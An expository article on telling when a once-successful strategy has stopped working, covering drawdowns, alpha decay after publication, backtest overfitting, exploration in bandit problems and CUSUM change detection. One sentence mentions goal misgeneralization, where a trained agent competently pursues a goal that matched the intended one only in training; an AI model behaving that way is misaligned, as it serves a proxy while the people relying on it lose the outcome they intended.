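# Recognizing When a Once-Successful Strategy Has Stopped Working

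## What it means for a strategy to stop working

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trading rule, a statistical model that a bank uses to approve loans, or a software agent's policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation. Strategies with a good record often stop producing good results because the world changes. Results also vary by chance, so it can be hard to tell whether a strategy has stopped working or is just having a bad run. Researchers in several fields study this problem under different names. In quantitative finance, they ask when to abandon an investment rule. In machine learning, they use the term concept drift when the data a model receives changes over time. Learning theorists study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a payoff only for the one it chose.

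### Two flat years

Suppose an investor uses a trading rule that, based on its record, she expects to earn 10% a year more than cash, with an annual standard deviation (volatility) of 10%. The Sharpe ratio, the customary measure of return per unit of risk, is the first number divided by the second. Here it is 1, which is respectable. If the rule then earns nothing above cash for two years, what should she conclude?

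She had expected to make about 20% over the two years. Scatter grows with the square root of time, so the standard deviation of a two-year result is about 14%, and a rule that still works would do this badly or worse about 8% of the time. That figure is worrying but doesn't settle the matter, because it is the chance of a flat spell given that the rule works. She wants the chance that the rule works given the flat spell, which also depends on how often such rules fail. According to *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026), every manager of a systematic strategy eventually has to decide, as she does, whether the losses are normal and should be endured or the edge has decayed.

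A strategy's edge is how much its expected result beats that of the best simple alternative. For her rule the alternative is cash, so the edge is 10% a year if the record is a fair guide. By chance, a strategy can lose money for a while despite having an edge, or make money without one, which makes it hard for her to judge from short-term results whether her rule still works.

### Four explanations

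The strategy may never have had an edge. If its designer tried 500 unrelated variants on ten years of old prices and kept the best, the winner would show a Sharpe ratio close to 1 even if all 500 were worthless. Or the edge may have been real but smaller than the record implied. A Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, by Landolfi's approximation, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. If the edge never existed, it can't recover, so the investor should stop using the strategy at once. She should also examine the search that produced it, because her other strategies may have come from the same search.

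A strategy may also lose money through bad luck while its edge is intact. Investors track bad spells by the drawdown, which is the fall in a strategy's cumulative result from its highest point. A drawdown has both a depth and a length, the time since that high point. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how long a drawdown can last by chance alone. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, observed at the end of ten years, there is a 5% chance that the current drawdown has already lasted more than about 2.1 years. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that it has lasted seven years or more. They think both managers and investors underestimate what a normal drawdown looks like. If luck fully explains the losses, the right response is to keep using the strategy unchanged, because adjusting a sound rule after a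 bad spell mostly fits it to noise.

The third possibility is edge decay, which investors call alpha decay, a lasting fall in an edge that was once real. She should cut the rule back, rebuild it or drop it. She should also be careful with averages, because eight years at 10% followed by two at zero still average 8% a year, which makes the rule look decent but describes neither period. Unlike an investor whose rule had only worked by chance, she has no reason to distrust the way she found hers. She should worry instead about any other rule she uses that depends on the same market conditions.

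Finally, the rule may be fine and the measure of success out of date. Suppose the rule was once her only investment, so its own return was the right score. Now it is a small part of a portfolio of shares, and she keeps it because it tends to make money in months when shares fall. Its return could then be flat for two years even though it did its job every time she needed it. She should fix the measure before judging the rule. In a worse case, the score stays high while the purpose fails, as in goal misgeneralization, where a trained agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

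Real cases can involve several of these at once. *Reports of Value's Death May Be Greatly Exaggerated* (Arnott, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) examines more than thirteen bad years for value investing, the practice of buying shares that are cheap relative to a company's accounts. It separates causes that might mean a style no longer works (overfitting to old data, structural change in the market, too many investors making the same trade) from causes that don't, such as bad luck. It also criticizes the standard practice of ranking companies by book value, which leaves out most of what a company spends on creating its own research, patents and skills. Counting that spending as an asset would have raised the style's average return since the 1990s from 1.7% to 3.1% a year.

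All four explanations fit the investor's account statement, but they call for incompatible responses. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their drawdown test cannot distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio. To separate the explanations, the investor needs information beyond the results: how many variants the designer tried, why the rule should make money, whether that reason still holds, and what she wanted the rule for.

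### Kinds of change

A setting is stationary when the link between actions and results stays the same over time. Individual results can still vary, as they do in roulette, where the odds are the same on every spin. In a nonstationary setting, the odds change, and a moment when they change is called a change point.

How easily someone can notice that a strategy has stopped working depends a good deal on how its results, and those of the alternatives, change. For example, a commuter drives to work by the main road, which takes her 30 minutes on average. The alternative, a lane through a village, takes 35.

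A strategy can stop working abruptly, as when the bridge on a driver's usual route closes one Monday morning. That day is the change point, and what she knew about the road is obsolete from then on. She notices at once, but only because the closure affects traffic much more than ordinary variation does. An equally sudden change in a trading rule's odds can stay hidden for years if it is small compared with the ordinary variation in returns.

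Change can be gradual. As builders put up new houses along a driver's road, her drive lengthens by a few seconds a month, so there is no single change point for her to find. The increase doesn't show from one month to the next, but it is large when she compares this year with the year she moved in.

Traffic also gets heavier every September when schools reopen and lighter again in July. This change is recurring, so a driver who discards what she knows about summer traffic each autumn has to relearn it every year.

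Then the council opens a bypass around the village, and the lane route drops to 20 minutes. Her drive on the main road still takes 30, so she can't detect the change by timing her own journeys, however carefully she does it. This is a dormant change, which leaves no trace in the data while she keeps to her current strategy. The term describes a change's visibility, while the other three describe timing, so a dormant change can also be abrupt, as this one was.

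The bypass shows why edge depends on a comparison. Her strategy used to beat the alternative by five minutes and now loses to it by ten, though its own results have not changed. The usual measure of such a loss is regret, the reward lost compared with the best choice available at each moment. She now incurs ten minutes of regret every morning without noticing. Theorists generally compute regret from average payoffs, so a lucky or unlucky day does not count. The best option stays the same in a stationary setting, but in a changing one it can vary over time, as *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2023) explains, so a learner that has found the best option may have to search again.

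### False alarms and detection delay

The investor wants a rule that tells her when to stop. The rule has to specify how bad results must get before she acts, and it can go wrong in two ways. It can give a false alarm, which is a signal that something has changed when nothing has. It can also signal a real change late, and the time between the change and the alarm is called the detection delay.

While her trading rule's edge is intact, its expected gain is about 0.8% a month, which is small compared with its monthly volatility of 2.9%. The rule therefore underperforms cash in about 39% of months even when it is working. If the edge disappears, that share rises only to 50%.

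Suppose a trader stops using a rule after two losing months in a row. If the rule loses its edge, she will stop about six months later on average, but she would also stop using a healthy rule after about nine months on average. If she instead waits for six losing months in a row, she would abandon a healthy rule only about once in forty years, but she would take ten and a half years on average to abandon one that had lost its edge.

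Counting losing months is a crude method because it ignores the size of the losses. Better methods detect failure sooner with the same rate of false alarms, but they still trade speed against false alarms, because a working rule will sometimes produce the same results as a failed one. If a trader adds a pattern of results to her list of reasons to stop, she drops failed rules sooner but also abandons more working ones. Checking daily instead of monthly doesn't help much, because the total gain over two years is the same either way. To improve the tradeoff, she needs more informative evidence, such as a direct check of whether the reason for the edge still holds.

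Where to set the alarm depends on how much harm each mistake does. A hospital monitor can be set to ring easily, since a nurse can check on the patient in a minute. A pension fund that abandons a good strategy pays to get out and back in, and misses whatever the strategy earns in between. Firms also misjudge how often their alarms will ring. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, argue that firms that evaluate performance through the Sharpe ratio dismiss up to three times as many skilful managers as they intended. They blame the assumption that returns are independent and follow a bell curve. The waiting times calculated above rest on the same assumption, so they could be quite inaccurate for real returns.

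### Choosing actions means choosing evidence

So far we have treated the investor as only observing her results, which is accurate for some problems. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts sun, for example, still sees the rain. But when an agent acts on its beliefs, the action it picks determines what it observes. The commuter who takes the main road learns about traffic there but not on the other routes.

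This means that if she overrates a route, she takes it and experience corrects her, but if she underrates one, she avoids it and the error can last indefinitely. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

A learner can underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above zero, but only once more if they did not. The learner then averages all the payoffs. About 59% of learners arrive at a negative estimate, even though the payoffs were drawn fairly and averaged correctly. Later observations dilute a good start much more than a bad one because the learner makes more of them after a good start.

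In a nonstationary setting, the lopsidedness hurts even an agent that made no mistake. The commuter was right about the village lane when she rejected it. Her belief became outdated when the bypass opened, but by then she had stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown this. Her own results will eventually show a decline in the option she uses, but not an improvement in one she has given up.

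Investors can evaluate a strategy they have abandoned more easily than most decision-makers can. Market prices are public, so someone who drops a trading rule can still compute what it would have earned, apart from the effect her own orders would have had on prices. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug has no such record of how her patients would have fared on it, and a robot cannot observe the outcome of a path it did not take.

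*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes a simulated agent that has learned to fetch a key before going to a locked door. The door then becomes permanently unlocked. The old routine still gets the agent through, so it has no failure to make it look for a better one, and if it does not explore, it may go on fetching the key forever. To discover the change, it would have to try the door without the key now and then, wasting a walk whenever the door was still locked.

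## Why successful strategies lose their edge

A strategy with a good record can start to earn less for three main reasons. The record may have been mostly luck, because someone tried many rules and kept the one that happened to do best. Other people may have copied the strategy and competed away its profit. Or conditions may have changed for reasons unrelated to the strategy.

The causes take effect at different times. Luck stops helping on the first day after the designer's data ends. Copying does harm only after other people learn the rule, and an outside change can hurt many strategies at once. Most of the measurements come from finance, because academics have published hundreds of trading rules on known dates, and anyone can use market prices to calculate what each rule earned afterward.

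### Keeping the best of many rules

A backtest applies a trading rule to old prices to find out what it would have earned. Suppose a designer backtests 100 unrelated rules on five years of prices, and none of them has any edge. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured ratios scatter around zero by chance. The standard error of each is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best rule will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 × 0.447 = 1.1.

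A single worthless rule would do that well less than 1% of the time. An investor who sees only the winning rule will think she has strong evidence that it works, but she should expect it to earn nothing from then on.

The length of the data matters more than the number of rules. If the designer had tried only 10 rules, the best would still show about 0.7, and with 10,000 it would show about 1.7. With 20 years of prices instead of five, the best of 100 would show less than 0.6. These figures assume the rules are unrelated. Variants of one idea tend to win and lose together, so a high result by luck is less likely among 100 variants than among 100 separate ideas.

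Selection also inflates the records of rules that do have an edge. Suppose true Sharpe ratios across rules average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over five years the measurement error is larger than that, so most of the difference between a good record and a bad one is noise. A rule with a measured ratio of 1.1 then has an expected true ratio of about 0.34, so its results will probably fall by about 70% even if nothing in the market changes.

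Researchers call it backtest overfitting when a designer chooses or adjusts a rule until it fits chance patterns in old data. This can happen even if the designer hasn't tried and discarded many rules, because moving a cutoff or leaving out a group of companies that doesn't fit can have the same effect.

### Before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate the effects of luck from those of competition. They collected 97 predictors of stock returns, such as company size and recent share price performance, from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they built a long-short portfolio, which buys the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bets against the fifth with the worst. They then compared returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of its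 data and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

Luck in the original data can't raise a portfolio's returns after those data end, so the 26% fall should include the full effect of luck. It may also include the effect of early trading, because academics circulate drafts before publication and some traders probably read them and act on them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper bound on the effect of luck and data mining. Publication doesn't change how much luck was in the original data, so they attribute the other 32 points of the decline to investors who learned about the predictor and traded on it. If early traders caused part of the 26%, the full effect of investors' trading is larger than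 32 points.

This argument holds only if the rest of the market stayed the same. Because the period after publication always comes last, a general decline in trading profits would produce a similar pattern. McLean and Pontiff checked for this by comparing each portfolio with the others in the same month, and they still found a 53% fall after publication. But with this method, the estimated fall before publication increases to about 31%, which leaves only about 22 percentage points to attribute to publication itself.

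They also found signs of the extra trading, which luck would not explain. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that the portfolios held, and investors increased their bets against the shares with poor predicted returns. A newly published portfolio also began to move more closely with other published portfolios and less closely with those not yet published, as one would expect if the same group of investors started trading all the published ones.

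The year-by-year figures don't fit the luck explanation very well either. A lucky result should vanish as soon as the data end, but McLean and Pontiff found no fall in the first twelve months afterward. They warn that estimates for single years are imprecise, so this is only weak evidence.

The average predictor kept some of its power, but investors may not be able to profit from it. The portfolios earned about 0.26% a month after publication, before trading costs. According to *Zeroing in on the expected returns of anomalies*, an investor should expect only 0.04% a month from the average anomaly (a pattern in returns that standard risk models don't explain) after paying the gap between buying and selling prices. Fees for borrowing shares to bet against them average 0.10% to 0.20% a month, which would exceed that return.

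*Out of Sample Alphas* (2025), which covers 177 published anomalies with data up to 2023, reaches a similar result without counting costs. A standard calculation, which uses hindsight, still shows a clearly positive average alpha after publication. When the calculation uses only portfolio weights that an investor could have set beforehand, the average is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

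### How much of the decline is competition?

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), Falck, Rej and Thesmar studied which features of a strategy predict a large fall in its Sharpe ratio after publication. They rebuilt 72 published strategies. Among those they could reproduce reasonably well, the ratio fell by 43% on average.

The year of publication was the best predictor of decay, explaining 30% of the variation. With each later year, the expected loss grew by five percentage points of the original Sharpe ratio. Unfortunately, both explanations predict this trend. Academics may have found the real patterns first and then turned to lucky ones, and hedge funds have also become quicker to exploit published findings.

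Other signs of overfitting explained a further 15%. Strategies decayed more if their formulas needed more than two operations, if their backtest results changed a lot when the researchers randomly removed a tenth of the shares, or if those results depended on a few extreme returns. Strategies that traded large companies, where competitors can invest more money cheaply, also decayed more. But these measures of how easily others could exploit a strategy added almost nothing once Falck and colleagues accounted for overfitting and publication year. They acknowledge better measures could change the ranking.

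They also found that performance started to drop about a year and a half before publication, and they doubt that incoming money can explain such a fast drop. But the timing points to competition. In McLean and Pontiff's collection, the original data ended almost five years before publication on average, and drafts typically appeared online about a year before publication. If the gaps were similar here, luck would have run out long before the drop began, and the drop would have begun around the time traders could first read the drafts.

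Falck and colleagues note that unpublished ideas leak out of a firm only slowly, so an investor with a private rule should worry less about imitators and more about overfitting than one using a published rule.

Data from other countries can help test both explanations, because academics discovered nearly all of these anomalies in American data. If the original results were luck, the anomalies should not appear elsewhere. If publication alone destroys profits, those profits should fall in every country, because investors everywhere can read the same journals. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States.

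In a 2017 draft covering 231 anomalies, Jacobs and Müller put the American decline at 60% to 65%. The average anomaly earned 0.49% a month in the other countries over the whole period, close to the American 0.58%. That is hard to explain if data mining produced most of the original results. Jacobs and Müller think the difference in decline most likely arose because trading against anomalies is harder outside the United States and funds have invested less money in it there, though part of the difference still puzzles them. On this view, competitors need cheap ways to trade, as well as knowledge of a strategy, to erode its returns.

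Falck and colleagues got weaker results abroad. Across eight foreign groups of shares, mostly in large companies, their strategies kept about 40% of the original American Sharpe ratio, after an adjustment for the smaller number of shares. This is compatible with Jacobs and Müller's finding, because they included many smaller companies, whose shares are harder for competitors to trade. The American decline could also have a cause specific to the United States that happened to arise after many of the strategies were published.

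### When the market itself changes

In 2001, American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. This change, called decimalization, made trading cheaper. In *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) estimated how much it contributed to the decline of 204 anomalies. Average returns fell from a peak of 1.6% a month around 2000 to 0.3% two decades later. Their regression links decimalization to 0.80 percentage points of the decline, or 61%, and publication to 0.14 points, or 11%. They attribute the remaining 28% to general changes in the market.

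There are two reasons to distrust this split. First, the regression adjusts separately for each calendar year, which absorbs any difference between, say, 1999 and 2003. The estimate for decimalization can therefore come only from comparing months within 2001, when share prices were still falling after the dot-com boom. Second, the total decline is measured from the highest point in the series, which probably includes some good luck. The 61% figure is best read as a sign that something important happened around 2001.

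Other evidence is mixed. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* reports that average returns from prominent anomalies roughly halved after decimalization, and links the fall to hedge fund assets, bets against shares and trading volume. But a later study by Auer and Rottmann, summarized in Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?*, extended the analysis worldwide and found no robust decline in most markets, including the United States.

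Even if decimalization mattered a great deal, it probably worked by increasing competition. Cheaper trading lets more people profit from a pricing error, and their trades correct it. A strategy can be public for years and keep its edge because it is too expensive to copy, then lose that edge when the cost falls.

Conditions can also return to normal after a good spell. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) examined 1,726 rules-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors between 2009 and 2025. Each had a backtest up to its launch date and a live record afterwards. With all returns scaled to a volatility of 10%, the average strategy earned 4.1% in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after, so its Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.4 to 0.1.

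Liu then grouped the strategies into fifths by how well others of the same type had done in the year before launch, compared with their long-run average. After launch, returns improved by about 0.8 points in the fifth with the worst conditions and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths with the best. A bank that launches a product after a good year for its type has chosen a favourable moment, even if the product's rule did not do well by chance. Liu found no sign that institutions launched strategies at each strategy's own peak.

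The regressions support this pattern less well than the group comparisons do. When Liu compared strategies of the same type and launch year, good conditions did not significantly predict a larger fall in a strategy's own return. Liu gives more weight to a test of returns relative to similar strategies. The coefficient there is positive and highly significant, and Liu reads it as greater decay after good conditions. But Liu defines decay as live return minus backtested return, so a positive coefficient means that these strategies' returns fell less relative to their peers. The simplest explanation is that returns fell across whole types of strategy at once.

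Liu suggests that investors cut their forecast of a strategy's live return by five percentage points for each standard deviation that conditions before launch were above normal. A strategy with a backtested return of 12% and conditions 1.5 standard deviations above normal would then be expected to return about −6% live. That cut seems too large. If conditions follow a bell curve, the averages of the best and worst fifths are almost three standard deviations apart, so a gap of about five points in returns between them implies a cut of less than two points per standard deviation.

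Liu also tested for crowding, in which so many investors hold the same positions that they reduce each other's returns. On average, strategies did not decay more when institutions launched many others of the same type in the same year. This is weak evidence against crowding, because Liu could count launches but could not see how much money investors put into them, and one large fund could crowd a trade more than twenty small ones.

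Competition and outside change make strategies less effective in other fields too, as when spammers learn to get past a filter. Some options also get worse just from being used. Markets are more complicated because competitors can make a strategy look better while they destroy it.

### Gains from a dying edge

Suppose a rule picks out cheap shares that return 4% a year more than their risk justifies. Other investors discover the rule and buy the same shares, which pushes the price up. Anyone who buys at the new price will earn less, but investors who already own the shares gain from the rise.

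Her gain depends on the shares' duration, which is roughly the percentage by which their price changes when buyers' expected return changes by one percentage point. If the abnormal return falls from 4% to 2% a year and the duration is five years, the price rises by about 5 × 2% = 10%. For example, if investors discount a single payment due in five years at 2% a year instead of 4%, its price rises by a factor of (1.04/1.02)⁵, or about 1.10.

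If the adjustment takes two years, she earns about 5% a year from it, plus the regular abnormal return, which averages 3% as it falls from 4% to 2%. The rule appears to earn 8% a year, twice its usual rate, while its edge is halving. After eight ordinary years at 4%, these two years raise her ten-year average to 4.8%, though she should now expect 2% a year.

Julien Pénasse analysed this effect in *Understanding Alpha Decay* (2022) and found that, for the anomalies researchers study most often, measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4% a year. The usual methods assume that alpha is constant, so a researcher can mistake the one-off gain for evidence that the anomaly will last. This mistake is most likely with new and popular products. For example, ESG funds, which choose companies by environmental, social and governance criteria, may show artificially high returns at first (University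 of Luxembourg, *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse*, 2022).

Repricing might explain why McLean and Pontiff saw no further fall in returns in the first two years after publication but larger falls in the third and fourth, since new money could have propped up returns for a while. The effect should be strongest for rules that hold the same shares for years, because a rule that replaces its holdings every month has little time to benefit from a lasting price rise. They found that slow-moving predictors decayed less after publication, but the difference was not statistically significant.

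The same arithmetic works in reverse if imitators give up and sell. The abnormal return can go back from 2% to 4%, and the price falls by about 10%. The investor who stays suffers a drawdown just as her prospects improve. When others can copy a strategy, an investor who relies on its recent returns can therefore misjudge both the direction and the size of the change in its prospects.

### Language models and copyable strategies

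Language models could shorten the life of a trading strategy by making it easier to copy. A fund once needed an analyst to read a paper, find the data and write the code, but a model can now do much of that work. Investors who ask similar models for new ideas may also get similar answers and crowd into the same trades without copying each other.

Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025) make the second argument in *AlphaAgent*, saying that language models rely too heavily on well-known patterns when they invent trading signals, and that this worsens crowding and speeds up decay. Their system is meant to prevent this. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis about the market, another turns it into a formula, and a third backtests the formula and returns the results for the next round.

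The system penalizes formulas that resemble known signals. It represents each formula as a tree of operations and finds the largest branch shared with any formula in a library of those signals. It also penalizes long formulas with many adjustable numbers, which can more easily fit chance patterns in old data, and uses a language model to penalize formulas that don't match the hypothesis. For instance, a signal meant to measure how easily a share trades should include something about trading volume or costs.

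In backtests from 2021 to 2024, AlphaAgent beat the market index by 11.0% a year on Chinese shares and 8.7% on American ones, after transaction fees. The best competing methods beat it by 5.0% and 2.8%. Tang and colleagues also measured the correlation between the signals' predictions and actual returns in China each year. Over five years, it stayed near 0.02 for AlphaAgent's signals but fell to about zero for three older sets of signals.

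These results show that AlphaAgent's signals kept working on historical prices that its own trades could not affect. Nobody was trading on the signals, so they could not become crowded. They might also last if investors used them, but we can't learn this from the backtest, because its prices would be the same however many funds used the system. The decline of the older signals doesn't answer the question either, since overfitting, rather than crowding, could have caused it.

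The reported returns may be too high for two further reasons. First, Tang and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds each and combined the best signals. If any data from the test years influenced that choice, part of the result is luck, as with the best of 100 worthless rules. Second, the backtests include fees but apparently not price impact, the cost a fund incurs when its own orders move the price. AlphaAgent's signals predict returns one day ahead, so a fund that follows them may have to trade heavily. If it replaced a tenth of its portfolio each day, a price impact of 0.1% on every purchase and sale would cost about 5% a year, more than half of the American gain.

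The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind those of 2026. Newer models might produce more original signals, but they could also make those signals easier for all other funds to find, so their effect on how long a strategy keeps working is unclear.

Tang and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect faster decay, but they don't measure whether language models have caused any. A better test would compare live strategies that a model can easily reproduce with strategies that depend on private data, before and after capable models became common. If models speed up copying, the first group should start to decay sooner after launch. The test would also have to allow for overfitting. Models make it easy to try 10,000 rules instead of 100, which raises the best Sharpe ratio that worthless rules would show by chance over five years from 1.1 to 1.7. Strategies' performance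 would then fall further after launch even if nobody copied them.

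## Detecting a drop from a stream of results

An investor can rarely see competitors copying her strategy, and she may not notice a change in the market until it has cost her money. But she can look for a drop in her returns. Statisticians have worked on detecting changes in a stream of results since factories began sampling goods from their production lines, and they have found the best possible method for the simplest version of the problem. Even that method takes years to detect a drop in the returns of an ordinary trading strategy.

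The investor discussed earlier has a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and an annual volatility of 10%. If we measure her results in units of annual volatility, a gain of 10% counts as 1. The rule then gains an average of 1 a year while it works and 0 if it loses its edge completely. In both cases, her total over T years has a standard deviation of √T.

### A test of fixed length

She could choose a test period in advance and, when it ends, compare her average result with a cutoff. Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of dropping a healthy rule and wants an 80% chance of catching one with no edge. Her average over T years has a standard error of 1/√T. The cutoff must be 1.645 standard errors below 1 to keep false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 standard errors above 0 to catch 80% of the failures. Both conditions hold when (1.645 + 0.84)/√T = 1, which gives T = 2.485², or about 6.2 years. The cutoff is then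 an average return of 3.4% a year.

The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference she wants to detect. She would need almost 25 years to tell a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0.5, but about a year and a half to tell 2 from 0.

This test works well only if the rule was either healthy or without an edge for the entire period. If the edge disappears halfway through, the expected average is 5% a year, and the test detects the failure only about a third of the time. She can't speed this up by repeating the test every month on all the data so far, because each repeat is another chance to reject a healthy rule by mistake. If she keeps testing with the cutoff at 1.645 standard errors, she is certain to do so eventually.

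### CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for inspecting results continuously, known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It has three parts.

The investor begins by giving each new result a score, the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how probable the result would be without an edge, divided by how probable it would be with the edge intact. If returns follow a bell curve, the two probabilities of a result x over t years are proportional to e^(−x²/2t) and e^(−(x−t)²/2t). Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm leaves

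score = t/2 − x.

The score is therefore proportional to how far the result falls short of the halfway point between a healthy rule and a failed one. For her that point is 5% a year, or 0.42% a month, so a 2% monthly loss scores +0.24 and a 2% gain scores −0.16. To detect a drop of size m in the Sharpe ratio, she multiplies the shortfall from the midpoint between the old and new ratios by m.

Next she adds up the scores. She doesn't know when the edge might have disappeared, so she doesn't know which date to start from. Starting on the first day works badly, because ten healthy years would push the sum to about −5, and if the rule then failed, the sum would take another ten years to return to zero. Page's solution was to reset the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. The sum then equals the evidence for a change at the most likely past date.

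Finally, she chooses a threshold, h, and stops using the rule when the total reaches it. Two flat years bring the total to at least 1, so the returns were at least e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable without an edge as with it. A threshold of 3 requires a ratio of e³ ≈ 20.

While the rule is healthy, the total drifts down by m²/2 a year, and after the drop it drifts up at the same rate, with a floor at zero and random variation throughout. If u(S) is the expected time until the alarm when the total stands at S, then (m²/2)(u″ − u′) = −1 before the drop and (m²/2)(u″ + u′) = −1 after it, with u′(0) = 0 and u(h) = 0. The solutions, starting from a total of zero, are:

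mean time to false alarm = (2/m²)(e^h − h − 1)

mean detection delay = (2/m²)(h − 1 + e^(−h))

With m = 1 and h = 3, a rule that still works runs for about 32 years on average before a false alarm, and the investor takes 4.1 years on average to detect that the edge has gone. The 4.1-year figure assumes the total was at zero when the edge disappeared, which is the worst case.

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, but the delay in detecting a drop grows only in proportion to it, so making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Doubling the time between them from 32 to 64 years adds about 1.2 years to the delay. Waiting for six losing months in a row takes ten and a half years to detect a failed rule, while a CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms takes about four and a half.

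Even with a mean of 32 years, about a quarter of healthy rules would set off the alarm within the first ten. The formulas also assume constant monitoring. If she checks only once a month and leaves the threshold at 3, she will miss some brief crossings, and the two averages will rise to roughly 48 and 4.7 years. She can lower the threshold to compensate.

In 1971 Gary Lorden compared all rules that have at least a given mean time between false alarms. He judged each by its mean delay in detecting a change when the date of the change and the results before it are the least favourable for detection. He proved that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM achieves the shortest delay exactly, however often false alarms occur.

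Their results require independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is abrupt and permanent. Under those conditions, no method that uses only the investor's returns can improve on 4.1 years in the worst case without more false alarms. She might do better on average if she knew how often such rules fail. Otherwise, she needs evidence from outside the returns to do better. A smaller drop takes longer to detect. If the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, a CUSUM designed for that drop, with a false alarm every 32 years, takes about 8.7 years.

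### Drawdown limits

Many funds that have never calculated a CUSUM do set a drawdown limit, which is almost the same thing. A drawdown grows with each loss, shrinks with each gain, and returns to zero when the strategy reaches a new high. It is therefore a CUSUM that measures shortfalls from a return of zero instead of from the halfway point of 5% a year.

A rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes (e^(2d) − 2d − 1)/2 years on average to reach a drawdown of d times its annual volatility, and a rule with no edge takes d² years. If this investor sets her limit at 2.12 times annual volatility, a 21% fall from the peak, the first rule reaches it after 32 years on average and the second after 4.5 years. She would detect a lost edge about five months sooner with the best possible method.

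A reference level of zero is halfway between Sharpe ratios of 1 and −1, so the drawdown limit is the optimal CUSUM for a strategy that goes from making money to losing it at the same rate. The table compares the mean delays when the Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and both methods give a false alarm every 32 years on average.

| Sharpe ratio after the change | CUSUM with h = 3 | Drawdown limit of 2.12 volatilities |
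|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 years | 10.4 years |
| 0 | 4.1 years | 4.5 years |
| −0.5 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| −1 | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

The drawdown limit is slower to detect partial decay but slightly faster to detect a strategy that has become harmful. A trading rule can easily become harmful because it still incurs trading costs after its edge is gone.

Investors often pull their money out of a hedge fund when its drawdown crosses a threshold, according to the book chapter *Drawdown Control*. In *Drawdowns*, Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues (2020) found that such rules are particularly useful for detecting managers who can no longer outperform, for instance because of staff turnover or because the fund has taken in too much money.

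This fits the reasoning behind Page's reset. If a manager has lost her skill, her early successes only make that harder to see, and a drawdown leaves out everything before the last peak. But if her skill hasn't changed, the whole record is the best evidence, and Van Hemert and colleagues advise investors to also look at overall measures such as the Sharpe ratio.

Van Hemert and colleagues also recommend adjusting the limit to account for how long a manager has been running the money, because a large drawdown from bad luck becomes more likely over time. Summarizing their simulations in *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric*, LeCompte reports that a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 10% volatility has a 43% chance of a 20% drawdown and a 9.9% chance of a 30% drawdown at some point in ten years.

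Deepening the limit over time protects experienced managers, but it also delays the detection of those who have lost their skill. In Landolfi's simulations of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, one in ten runs has a drawdown of at least 1.32 volatilities within one year, and one in ten has a drawdown of at least 2.16 within five. If the limit follows those figures, a manager who loses all skill would take about 1.7 years on average to breach the one-year limit and 4.7 years to breach the five-year limit. With a constant limit, however, the risk of a false alarm stays roughly the same each year, so the chance of eventually dismissing a good manager keeps growing.

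Van Hemert and colleagues note that firing good managers is especially expensive when replacements are hard to find. Under a less drastic rule in LeCompte's summary, the investor halves the investment when losses reach the limit and restores it after the fund has recovered half of the loss. This reduces risk but generally also reduces expected return, unless the investor takes more risk elsewhere.

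### What a 5% limit means

Rej and colleagues derived limits for the depth and length of the drawdown a strategy is in on a given date. For a strategy with a ten-year record and a true Sharpe ratio of SR, there is a 5% chance that the drawdown is deeper than about 1.50/SR times its annual volatility, and a 5% chance that it has lasted longer than about 2.14/SR² years. Halving the Sharpe ratio therefore doubles the depth limit and quadruples the length limit, except that no drawdown can last longer than the record.

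Once a strategy has been running for a long time, the chance that its current drawdown exceeds d is about e^(−2·SR·d). The depth limit is the value of d at which this chance equals 5%, which is ln(20)/(2·SR), or 1.50/SR. For the investor's rule, that is a fall of 15% from the peak.

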